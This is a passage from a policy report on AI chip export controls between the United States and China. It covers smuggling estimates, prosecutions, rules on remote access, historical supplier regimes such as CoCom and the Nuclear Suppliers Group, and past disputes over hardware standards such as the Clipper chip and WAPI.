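C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that had passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, usually inside larger contracts with little-known suppliers. These records confirm the routes but cover less than 1% of the value that the Malaysian trade gap suggests.

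The width of Epoch AI's range matters more for an agreement than its midpoint. The lower and upper ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to do more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, which is the threshold for the loosest ban in the proposals compared earlier. Epoch AI's figures also imply that smuggled chips could make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power. American intelligence agencies may know more, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that they keep a credible estimate.

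Counting chips should be easier with Beijing's help. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the police there have no reason to investigate dealers or seize their records. Under an agreement, Beijing could outlaw unregistered chips and require dealers to account for past sales. But if the Chinese government itself were hiding chips, American officials would again have to rely on court cases, informants and gaps in trade data.

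### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department charged three men connected with the American server manufacturer Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors brought the charges in 2026. They allege that about $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers went to an intermediary in another country, more than the intermediary could have stored or used. They also allege that most of the servers it ordered for the defendants went on to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

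Inspectors did visit the site in this case, which is also the source of the dummy servers mentioned in the previous section. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public, so the government knew more than the public record showed. But prosecutors say servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars had crossed the border within two months. Penalties that come a year later would do little to stop a government that needed the chips for a single training run.

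The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to match sales records to the chips on site. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, leaving some 50,000, or more than a third, unexplained.

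American officials have been investigating whether Megaspeed broke export rules, which the company has denied doing. C4ADS describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque and says that some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The missing chips could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalogue, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. An inventory under an agreement would also compare sales with site counts, so it would need a deadline for explaining gaps and a way to find out who really owns a company.

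### The price of a chip in China

Prices give some indication of Chinese companies' unmet demand for chips, which counts of smuggled chips can't measure. In October 2026, a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B300 chips reportedly cost about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China. Buyers would be unlikely to pay more than four times the foreign price if the chips were easy to get, so the controls seem to make the newest chips scarce.

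A markup of $2.2 million a rack is also a large reward for smuggling. In the cases from 2024 and 2025 that Epoch AI studied, smuggled chips typically sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The wider gap in 2026 might mean that enforcement had improved or that demand for newer chips had risen faster than supply, but one reported price isn't enough to tell which.

According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), buyers still take the risk because of the markup. It also reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This condition targets companies that legally buy chips to rent to Chinese customers, a practice that appeared to be lawful until November 2026.

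### Renting chips abroad

Remote access lets a Chinese company use chips in another country, such as Malaysia, without importing them. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules because the customer received no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it left unclear whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there grew to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

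BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS considers applications case by case.

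Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as an aggregate TPP of 12 million at one data centre or across linked ones. That equals 7.5×10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second at peak speed, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit falls between the licensing levels that Miotti and Aguirre proposed for all countries, so Washington has adopted a capacity threshold much like theirs for customers from rival countries.

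A company renting just under the limit could still train a large model. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. The company might also rent from several data centres that had no links with one another, then connect the jobs itself over the internet. The advances in distributed training described earlier would make that more useful.

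The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre starts giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already over that limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Companies have to do most of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how data centres vet their customers, including who owns them. If a data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald say would still leave it short of resources. They suggest that auditors could check how much capacity cloud companies give each customer,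 and rate this method as moderately effective but fairly intrusive.

"Commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt from the licence requirement. A data centre would have to tell this work apart from training a general-purpose model, which can use the same chips. BIS has written this distinction into law, but the engineers discussed earlier are still learning to verify it, and a customer could exploit it by describing its work falsely.

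BIS sees a high risk of diversion in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so an additional rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer has an American parent company and the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures could help with an international chip count, but Malaysia would be requiring them under American pressure.

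### Washington's changes of direction

If the United States and China negotiated a hardware agreement, Washington might offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections or limits. The recent record gives Beijing reason to worry about how long such an offer would last.

| American decision | What followed |
|---|---|
| January 2025: the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | The Trump administration drops it in May 2025 and formally rescinds it in November 2026 |
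| April 2025: the Trump administration requires licences for the H20 | It allows sales again in July 2025 |
| January 2026: BIS opens the way for H200 sales | Few orders arrive, and Nvidia says in November that it has stopped selling them |
| May 2026: BIS says honest data-centre operators need not shut down | BIS requires licences for large rentals in November |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and treated three groups of countries differently. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule's country quotas would apply to a huge range of ordinary products regardless of their use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule.

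The H200 policy was a much bigger change for China. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales, and the following month BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) gives the new limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed them. The memory limit also addressed the feature that had made the H20 more useful than its TPP suggested.

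Under the conditions in the Federal Register rule (2026), China could receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers did, and a laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. Buyers also had to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) adds that, at the same time, Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance.

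*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the rule could allow the sale of up to a million chips. Measured by arithmetic speed, a million chips would have provided more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

With its November rule on renting, BIS now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, despite its earlier advice. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals significant but contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. An agreement would be harder to rely on if either government could later say that its terms had always meant something else.

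American departments also disagreed about the rule. A BIS press release (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether one department's promise would survive another's opposition.

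Such doubts could sharply reduce the value of an American concession to Beijing. With the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier, a concession worth 1 a year has a total value of 5 if it is certain to last. If there is an even chance each year that Washington will withdraw it for good, the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Beijing would therefore demand a concession roughly three times as large in return for the same inspections. American officials would also still know where China's data centres were after a concession was withdrawn.

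Washington had never promised China that it would keep these export policies, so changing them broke no commitment and doesn't mean that it would break an arms control agreement. A promise to admit inspectors to American data centres would be a different kind of obligation. Still, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) observes that the government increasingly uses export controls for broader foreign policy purposes, rather than mainly for national security. That makes a trade more conceivable, but also makes the controls more likely to change whenever relations change.

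Congress is trying to make the policy harder to reverse. The Standard reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House backing to strip the annual defence bill of a milder measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies first choice of AI chips. Eastland attributes part of the change in mood to a scandal over press reports linking Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy.

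If passed, the AI Overwatch Act would make a restriction on Blackwell chips more credible. But it would also give a president much less freedom to trade those chips for inspections, at least during the ban.

### Beijing's response

The 2022 analysis on Mondaq predicted a serious policy response from China. Much of that response has been to buy fewer American chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over the chip's alleged security risks and then restricted imports of it. China responded similarly to the H200, which is several times faster. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies "try to build out their own chip stack". Nvidia reported in August 2026 that its sales to Chinese data centres were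 close to zero.

Bessent had an interest in describing demand as weak, because his department had just pushed through tighter controls and weak demand suggested they would cost little in lost sales. His claim that China is "probably many years behind" also helps him defend the controls. But Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to sell H200s, so its near-zero sales support his claim that there were few orders. They don't show why orders were scarce. Beijing's discouragement, the American conditions and doubts about future supply could all have contributed.

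China's most effective countermeasure was restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and in many electronic and military products. China processes most of the world's supply. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. In October it announced far broader controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths.

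Washington had just extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October 2025, each government agreed to suspend its latest measure for a year. The two governments can therefore trade concessions on export controls, but here they were mostly undoing steps from the previous few weeks, and the main American limits on AI chips stayed in place.

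Chinese companies are also making more of their own chips. Huawei said its Ascend 950 would do about a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half as many as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei has a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

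Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Nvidia's output is growing so fast that Huawei's might still increase even as the percentage falls. Even a small percentage can mean a lot of chips. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, 4% would be 400,000, enough for forty clusters of 10,000.

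Memory appears to be the main constraint on Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips, which need high-bandwidth memory as well as processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would soon have enough capacity to stop limiting Ascend production. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced output to rise from 45,000 wafers (silicon discs that each yield many chips) a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei had also been using up a stock of processors from TSMC.

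### Leverage or a separate supply chain

The evidence partly supports two opposing arguments about the controls. Defenders can argue that scarcity gives Washington leverage, because China might accept inspections or limits in exchange for hardware that the United States controls. Critics can reply that scarcity pushes China to build a separate supply chain, and that American standards will not apply to its chips once it has one.

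AI chips are scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. It also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption in chip supplies as the United States. The high price of B300 racks in China suggests that buyers there would value legal access.

It is less clear whether the Chinese government values American chips enough to make concessions for them. Washington offered H200s without requiring inspections or limits on AI in return, and orders were still scarce. This suggests that offering access to older American chips would not win many concessions. Blackwell chips might be a stronger inducement, but the Trump administration opposes selling them to China and Congress is about to forbid it.

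The interests of Chinese companies and the Chinese government differ. A company that is short of computing power benefits from every Nvidia chip it can get. Beijing has to consider what would happen if Washington cut off the supply again, and it wants Huawei to have customers. High black-market prices are evidence of demand from companies, but an agreement would need the consent of the government, whose restrictions on H20 imports suggest different priorities.

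China's effort to build its own chip industry began before the export controls that critics blame for it. In 2014, China announced that it intended to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. That was four years before Washington began to strengthen its chip controls more generally, and eight years before the controls on AI chips. The controls may have made the effort more urgent, but Beijing would have supported Huawei in any case.

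Comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 cannot show how much difference they made, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips rose sharply everywhere. No other country is similar enough to China to show what would have happened without the controls. The controls also affect Huawei in two opposite ways. They remove Nvidia, its strongest competitor, from the Chinese market, but they make it harder for Huawei to get memory and manufacturing equipment, and observers see only the combined result. Without the controls, Huawei's small share of world production might have been larger, or it might have been smaller because Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia.

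Both arguments could be right at different times. American leverage should be greatest while Chinese chips are scarce and poor, and it would shrink if China learned to make enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that Huawei is still some years from being able to replace Nvidia, provided it can't get foreign memory. Large stocks of smuggled or domestic memory would shorten that time, and they would be at least as hard for outsiders to count as chips are.

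A wide gap can also make an agreement less attractive to China. If the two countries froze their AI computing power at present levels, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. This is the laggard's fear described earlier, so Beijing would be asked to accept the tightest inspections when it liked the terms least. A limit that let China catch up might be easier for Beijing to accept, but American officials who value the lead would be unlikely to offer one.

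A separate supply chain would end Washington's ability to impose a standard on China by attaching conditions to chips. Beijing could still adopt a shared standard and order Huawei to follow it. Chinese officials might even be more comfortable with checks on Chinese-designed chips, since they would worry less about American backdoors. However, the United States would lose the sales records that now help it count China's chips.

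## What supplier regimes achieved without their rivals

China's chipmakers still depend on tools from the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington has tried to restrict their access through its allies as well as American law. Western governments have run supplier regimes like this since 1949. Their record shows how far producers can hold back a rival that has agreed to nothing, and whether they can later admit that rival and turn their controls into general rules.

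| Arrangement | Members | How they decide | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 Western-aligned states by the end | Unanimously, including on exceptions | National laws and American pressure | Made Soviet imports slower and dearer, with many leaks |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states, including Russia but not China | By consensus on lists, alone on sales | National laws | Common lists that change slowly |
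| Dutch-Japanese-American arrangement, 2023 | Three states | Unpublished understanding | National laws | Stopped sales of the best tools but not all servicing |
| Pax Silica, since 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | No stated rule | None of its own | Shared aims and working groups |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since the 1970s | 48 states, including Russia and China | By consensus | National laws, with inspections of buyers | Common export conditions, with disputed exceptions |

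### CoCom's lists and exceptions

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, operated from Paris without a treaty. Its members kept common lists of the weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods they would withhold from the Communist bloc. Computers were on the industrial list. Every member had to agree to any change to the lists, which each government then applied through its own laws.

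A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. This gave the United States a veto over its allies' sales, though it also sought many exceptions for its own companies. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped agreeing to most exceptions for Soviet buyers. But it couldn't add items to the lists on its own, and European governments generally wanted more trade with the East than the United States did.

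Some exceptions came with monitoring. In *Safeguarding Détente* (2022), the historian Mario Daniels describes how the United States allowed sales of powerful computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s on condition that Western staff could check how they were used. Soviet officials accepted this because they wanted the computers. This is an encouraging precedent for trading access to chips for inspections, but a limited one, because the sales involved few machines, at civilian sites, and the Soviet Union gained no right to inspect American computers.

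### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler type that CoCom allowed.

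An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale in 1985, when the machines were already in a Leningrad shipyard. Japanese officials at first found no violation. CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so Japan and Norway brought prosecutions, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived.

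The case resembles the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The paperwork was false, the exporting government had little reason to look closely, and the penalties came years too late to keep the technology from its user.

### What the embargo did to Soviet computing

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, but historians blame much of this on Soviet decisions. Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying Western chips meant the Soviet industry was always late, and that it had too few civilian customers to learn from. The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM's System/360 computers went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next range. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames rivalry between ministries for the failure of plans for a national computer network.

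Soviet buyers also evaded the embargo. American intelligence reported in 1985 that they had illegally acquired more than 2,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. They had trouble using it well, partly because spare parts were hard to get. So CoCom probably made Soviet computing more expensive and less reliable, but nobody can say how much of the gap it caused.

The Soviet case is a poor guide to how China will cope with export controls. Chinese chipmakers have a huge civilian market with many commercial customers, which should make them better than the Soviets were at replacing what they can't buy.

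### Wassenaar's consensus rule

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed. Its members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 with Russia among its founders. Members agreed not to direct it against any state or group of states. China has never joined. Taiwan isn't a member either, although it applies similar controls.

Wassenaar members still need consensus to change their lists, but they can no longer veto one another's exports. Under "national discretion", each government decides whether to license an export, and for some goods it tells the others when it refuses. In 2018, for example, the Netherlands licensed ASML to send an extreme-ultraviolet machine to SMIC in China, although such machines were on the Wassenaar list. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019. The block on these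 machines, probably the most important restriction on China's chip industry, therefore came from American pressure on one ally.

The consensus rule did not always prevent action on chips. In December 2021, members agreed to control software for designing an advanced kind of transistor, and the United States added the control to its own rules eight months later. Russia invaded Ukraine during those eight months, and after that it was unlikely to consent to new controls aimed at itself or its partners.

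The United States issued its October 2022 chip rules without waiting for Wassenaar. In September 2024 it unilaterally controlled more technologies, including quantum computers and some chipmaking tools, and waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This avoided Russia's veto but was slower than a common decision would have been, because each ally had to legislate separately. The change was awkward for European Union members because the EU's common list is based largely on Wassenaar's.

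### The 2023 arrangement on chipmaking tools

In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, the two other countries that make the most important chipmaking tools. The three governments published no text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines in September. DUV machines print less finely than extreme-ultraviolet ones, which ASML already could not sell to China. Chinese companies had nine to eleven months after the American rules of October 2022 to buy equipment the allies had not yet restricted.

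The Dutch rules also left out some older DUV machines at first. Chipmakers can use them to make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times, though this is slower and wastes more chips. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that wants tighter controls, claims that gaps in the allied rules let Chinese companies import hundreds of these machines.

Servicing was the other gap. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies can still do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the main Japanese toolmaker, keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to adjust machines and replace parts.

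### The MATCH Act

Congress is now trying to close both gaps. The bill's full name describes its aim, and its original terms are in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese plants to cover.
2. American diplomats press allied suppliers to adopt equivalent controls, and may offer incentives.
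3. Within 150 days, the two departments certify whether each ally has done so. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. If diplomacy has failed, Commerce applies American controls to the ally's exports and servicing.

If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension, to adopt their own controls. The United States would claim authority over any foreign tool with American content, however little. It could lift its controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

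The bill mainly targets tools that China can't yet replace. Apart from a fixed minimum list, it covers equipment only if no country of concern makes a comparable product in large enough volumes to meet 75% of those countries' demand. That way, allied companies wouldn't have to give up sales that Chinese competitors could easily take over.

The MATCH Act is part of the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, and Congress had not passed it by early December. Eastland reports one concession to toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

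Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The government prefers to judge licences case by case. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore have little effect on them at first, which makes servicing more important.

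IO+ expects the output of Chinese plants to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining their machines. ChinaTalk is more doubtful. Most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese and could keep doing it for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers in lithography machines, although unauthorised vendors already sell some. China's own etching and deposition tools, which carve and coat the silicon, are close to the standard needed for advanced chips, but its lithography machines are not.

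Forcing allies to comply has failed before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act would meet less resistance, because talks with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on for years and the dispute threatens companies' profits more than national security.

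Like the AI Overwatch Act, the bill would leave a president with less to trade for Chinese inspections. ChinaTalk counts this as a strength, because American negotiators could tell Beijing that only Congress can change the rules. But a joint count of chips would need Dutch help, and the Dutch government might be less willing to give it after losing control of its own export policy.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

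Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, requires much less of its members. Seven countries signed at the start and 25 had done so by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they commit to working together on everything from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They also recognise the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which leaves each country with its own policy.

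Pax Silica's members hope to gain investment and technology, whereas CoCom's mainly gave up sales. Pax Silica's founding declaration offers trusted partners the prospect of access to "the full stack" of AI technology. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up approved partners' shipments of AI goods through Panama, with checks on cargo. He presented it as a way to cut delays, but its records might one day help track chips.

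On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed to protect two broad categories:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks.
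- **Critical infrastructure** includes the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

AI chips would count as sensitive technologies, but the signatories did not specify which chips, which buyers to refuse or how to settle a disagreement. They resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed so far include one on supply chains and one on security. These groups might eventually write a control list. For now, a signatory could sell almost anything to China without clearly breaking the declaration.

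The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica in June, and its government presented membership as a way to strengthen the Dutch position in the global chip industry in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). Taiwan has only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. A control list agreed by the ten signatories would therefore not bind the home governments of ASML and TSMC.

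### China's objection to exclusive groupings

The State Department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country. But the day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reported.

China has made a similar case at the United Nations since 2021 through a resolution on the peaceful use of technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors for the first version, including China, Russia and Pakistan. The resolution links countries' right to use technology peacefully with efforts to prevent the spread of weapons. Chinese officials use it to argue against export controls they consider excessive.

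The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a new version by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. Abstentions fell by eight and 19 more countries took part, so China's gains seem to have come mainly from countries that had not taken a side.

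The General Assembly adopted the resolution for a fourth time in late 2026. In Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says the result shows that building a "technology iron curtain" is unpopular. Such resolutions don't oblige anyone to lift export controls, and countries that support them can still join an American initiative. Kazakhstan, for example, sponsored the 2021 version, and The National lists it as a member of Pax Silica.

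China restricts exports of its own rare earths, so its objection is more convincing as a complaint about who writes the rules than as opposition to restrictions in general. Writing a hardware rule together with the United States would answer part of that complaint. But the resolution asks for fewer restrictions on technology, so the countries that voted for it have not endorsed new limits on chips, regardless of who writes them.

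### Can a supplier club become universal?

Optimists can point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for exports of nuclear material and equipment. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments then began meeting in London. The group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

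This supports the idea less than it seems to, because the Soviet Union, the United States' main rival, was one of the group's seven original members. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the group's rules placed no limit on their own arsenals.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, after two decades of gradual steps. It entered the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and tightened its nuclear export rules later in the 1990s. It also stood to gain nuclear cooperation with the United States. An agreement signed in 1985 took effect only in 1998, after Beijing had promised to end nuclear assistance to Iran. By the time China joined the group, it had been a nuclear power for forty years, so membership did not threaten its own programme.

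| Condition | Nuclear exports in 2004 | AI chips in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, for the most advanced chips and tools |
| China is itself a supplier | Yes, it had sold reactors abroad | Partly, though it makes too few for its own needs |
| Members agree on whom to refuse | Largely | No, because China is the main target |
| Members keep what they already have | Yes, including nuclear weapons | Not under a treaty that limits training |
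| A wider treaty and inspectors exist | Yes | No |
| Inspectors can check civilian use | Usually, by accounting for nuclear material | Only partly, with immature methods |

AI chips clearly meet only the first condition. The most serious obstacle is the disagreement over whom to refuse. The main purpose of the present controls is to hold China back, and a chip regime could admit China only if the United States stopped using it for that purpose.

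The history of other regimes suggests that admitting a rival also has drawbacks. The Western governments that had run CoCom brought Russia into its successor, but gave up their veto over one another's sales. China applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts missile exports, but the members did not agree to admit it, partly because of doubts about its export record. In a regime that decides by consensus, any one member can keep a rival out, and a rival that is admitted can block later changes.

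The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not stop China or the United States from making exceptions for their partners. After joining in 2004, China supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which doesn't accept inspections of all its nuclear sites. Beijing said it had promised the reactors before it joined, but American officials disputed this. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the requirement to accept such inspections, and China has since opposed India's membership.

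The United States and China could copy the nuclear group more closely by agreeing to keep advanced chips from terrorists, criminal groups and perhaps some governments. They would need to agree on what counts as an advanced chip and which buyers are barred, and to share some sales records. Nvidia and Huawei could keep selling to everyone else. This rule would be much easier to accept than a limit on training, because neither government would have to let inspectors into its data centres or give up any chips.

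## Why shared security standards for hardware have failed or succeeded

Even a rule limited to sales would work better if both countries could confirm that a chip was genuine. To do so, one country would often have to rely on security features designed by the other's companies. Governments have argued over this problem for telephones, wireless networks, small electronic devices and personal computers. Only the standard for personal computers won China's support without a defeat for either country, and that success was partial.

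### The Clipper chip

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, which would encrypt phone calls but let American officials with legal authority decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, designed the chip's encryption algorithm and kept it secret.

Each chip had its own key. Two government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an office of the Treasury, each kept half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. With every call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police with a warrant could use the serial number to request both halves of the chip's key, then decrypt the call.

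NIST adopted the Escrowed Encryption Standard as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. Technology companies doubted that foreign customers would buy phones that the American government could tap, and civil liberties groups objected to the government having that power at home. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), by Matt Blaze of AT&T, then described a flaw in the design. The receiving chip used a checksum with only 65,536 possible values to test the block of data that gave police access to a call. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average, and then use strong encryption that the police couldn't undo.

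Few customers outside the American government bought Clipper phones. The government also failed to persuade the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to recommend key escrow in its 1997 encryption guidelines. If America's allies would not rely on keys that the American government held, China is even less likely to.

### WAPI

China tried to impose its own standard ten years after Clipper. Wi-Fi's original encryption was easy to break, and in 2001 China's Ministry of Information Industry organised Chinese companies and research institutes to write a safer alternative. This alternative, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), became a national standard in May 2003. As Gao recounts in *WAPI* (2008), the authorities then banned the manufacture, import and sale of wireless equipment without it from 1 December 2003. They soon extended the deadline for foreign companies to June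 2004.

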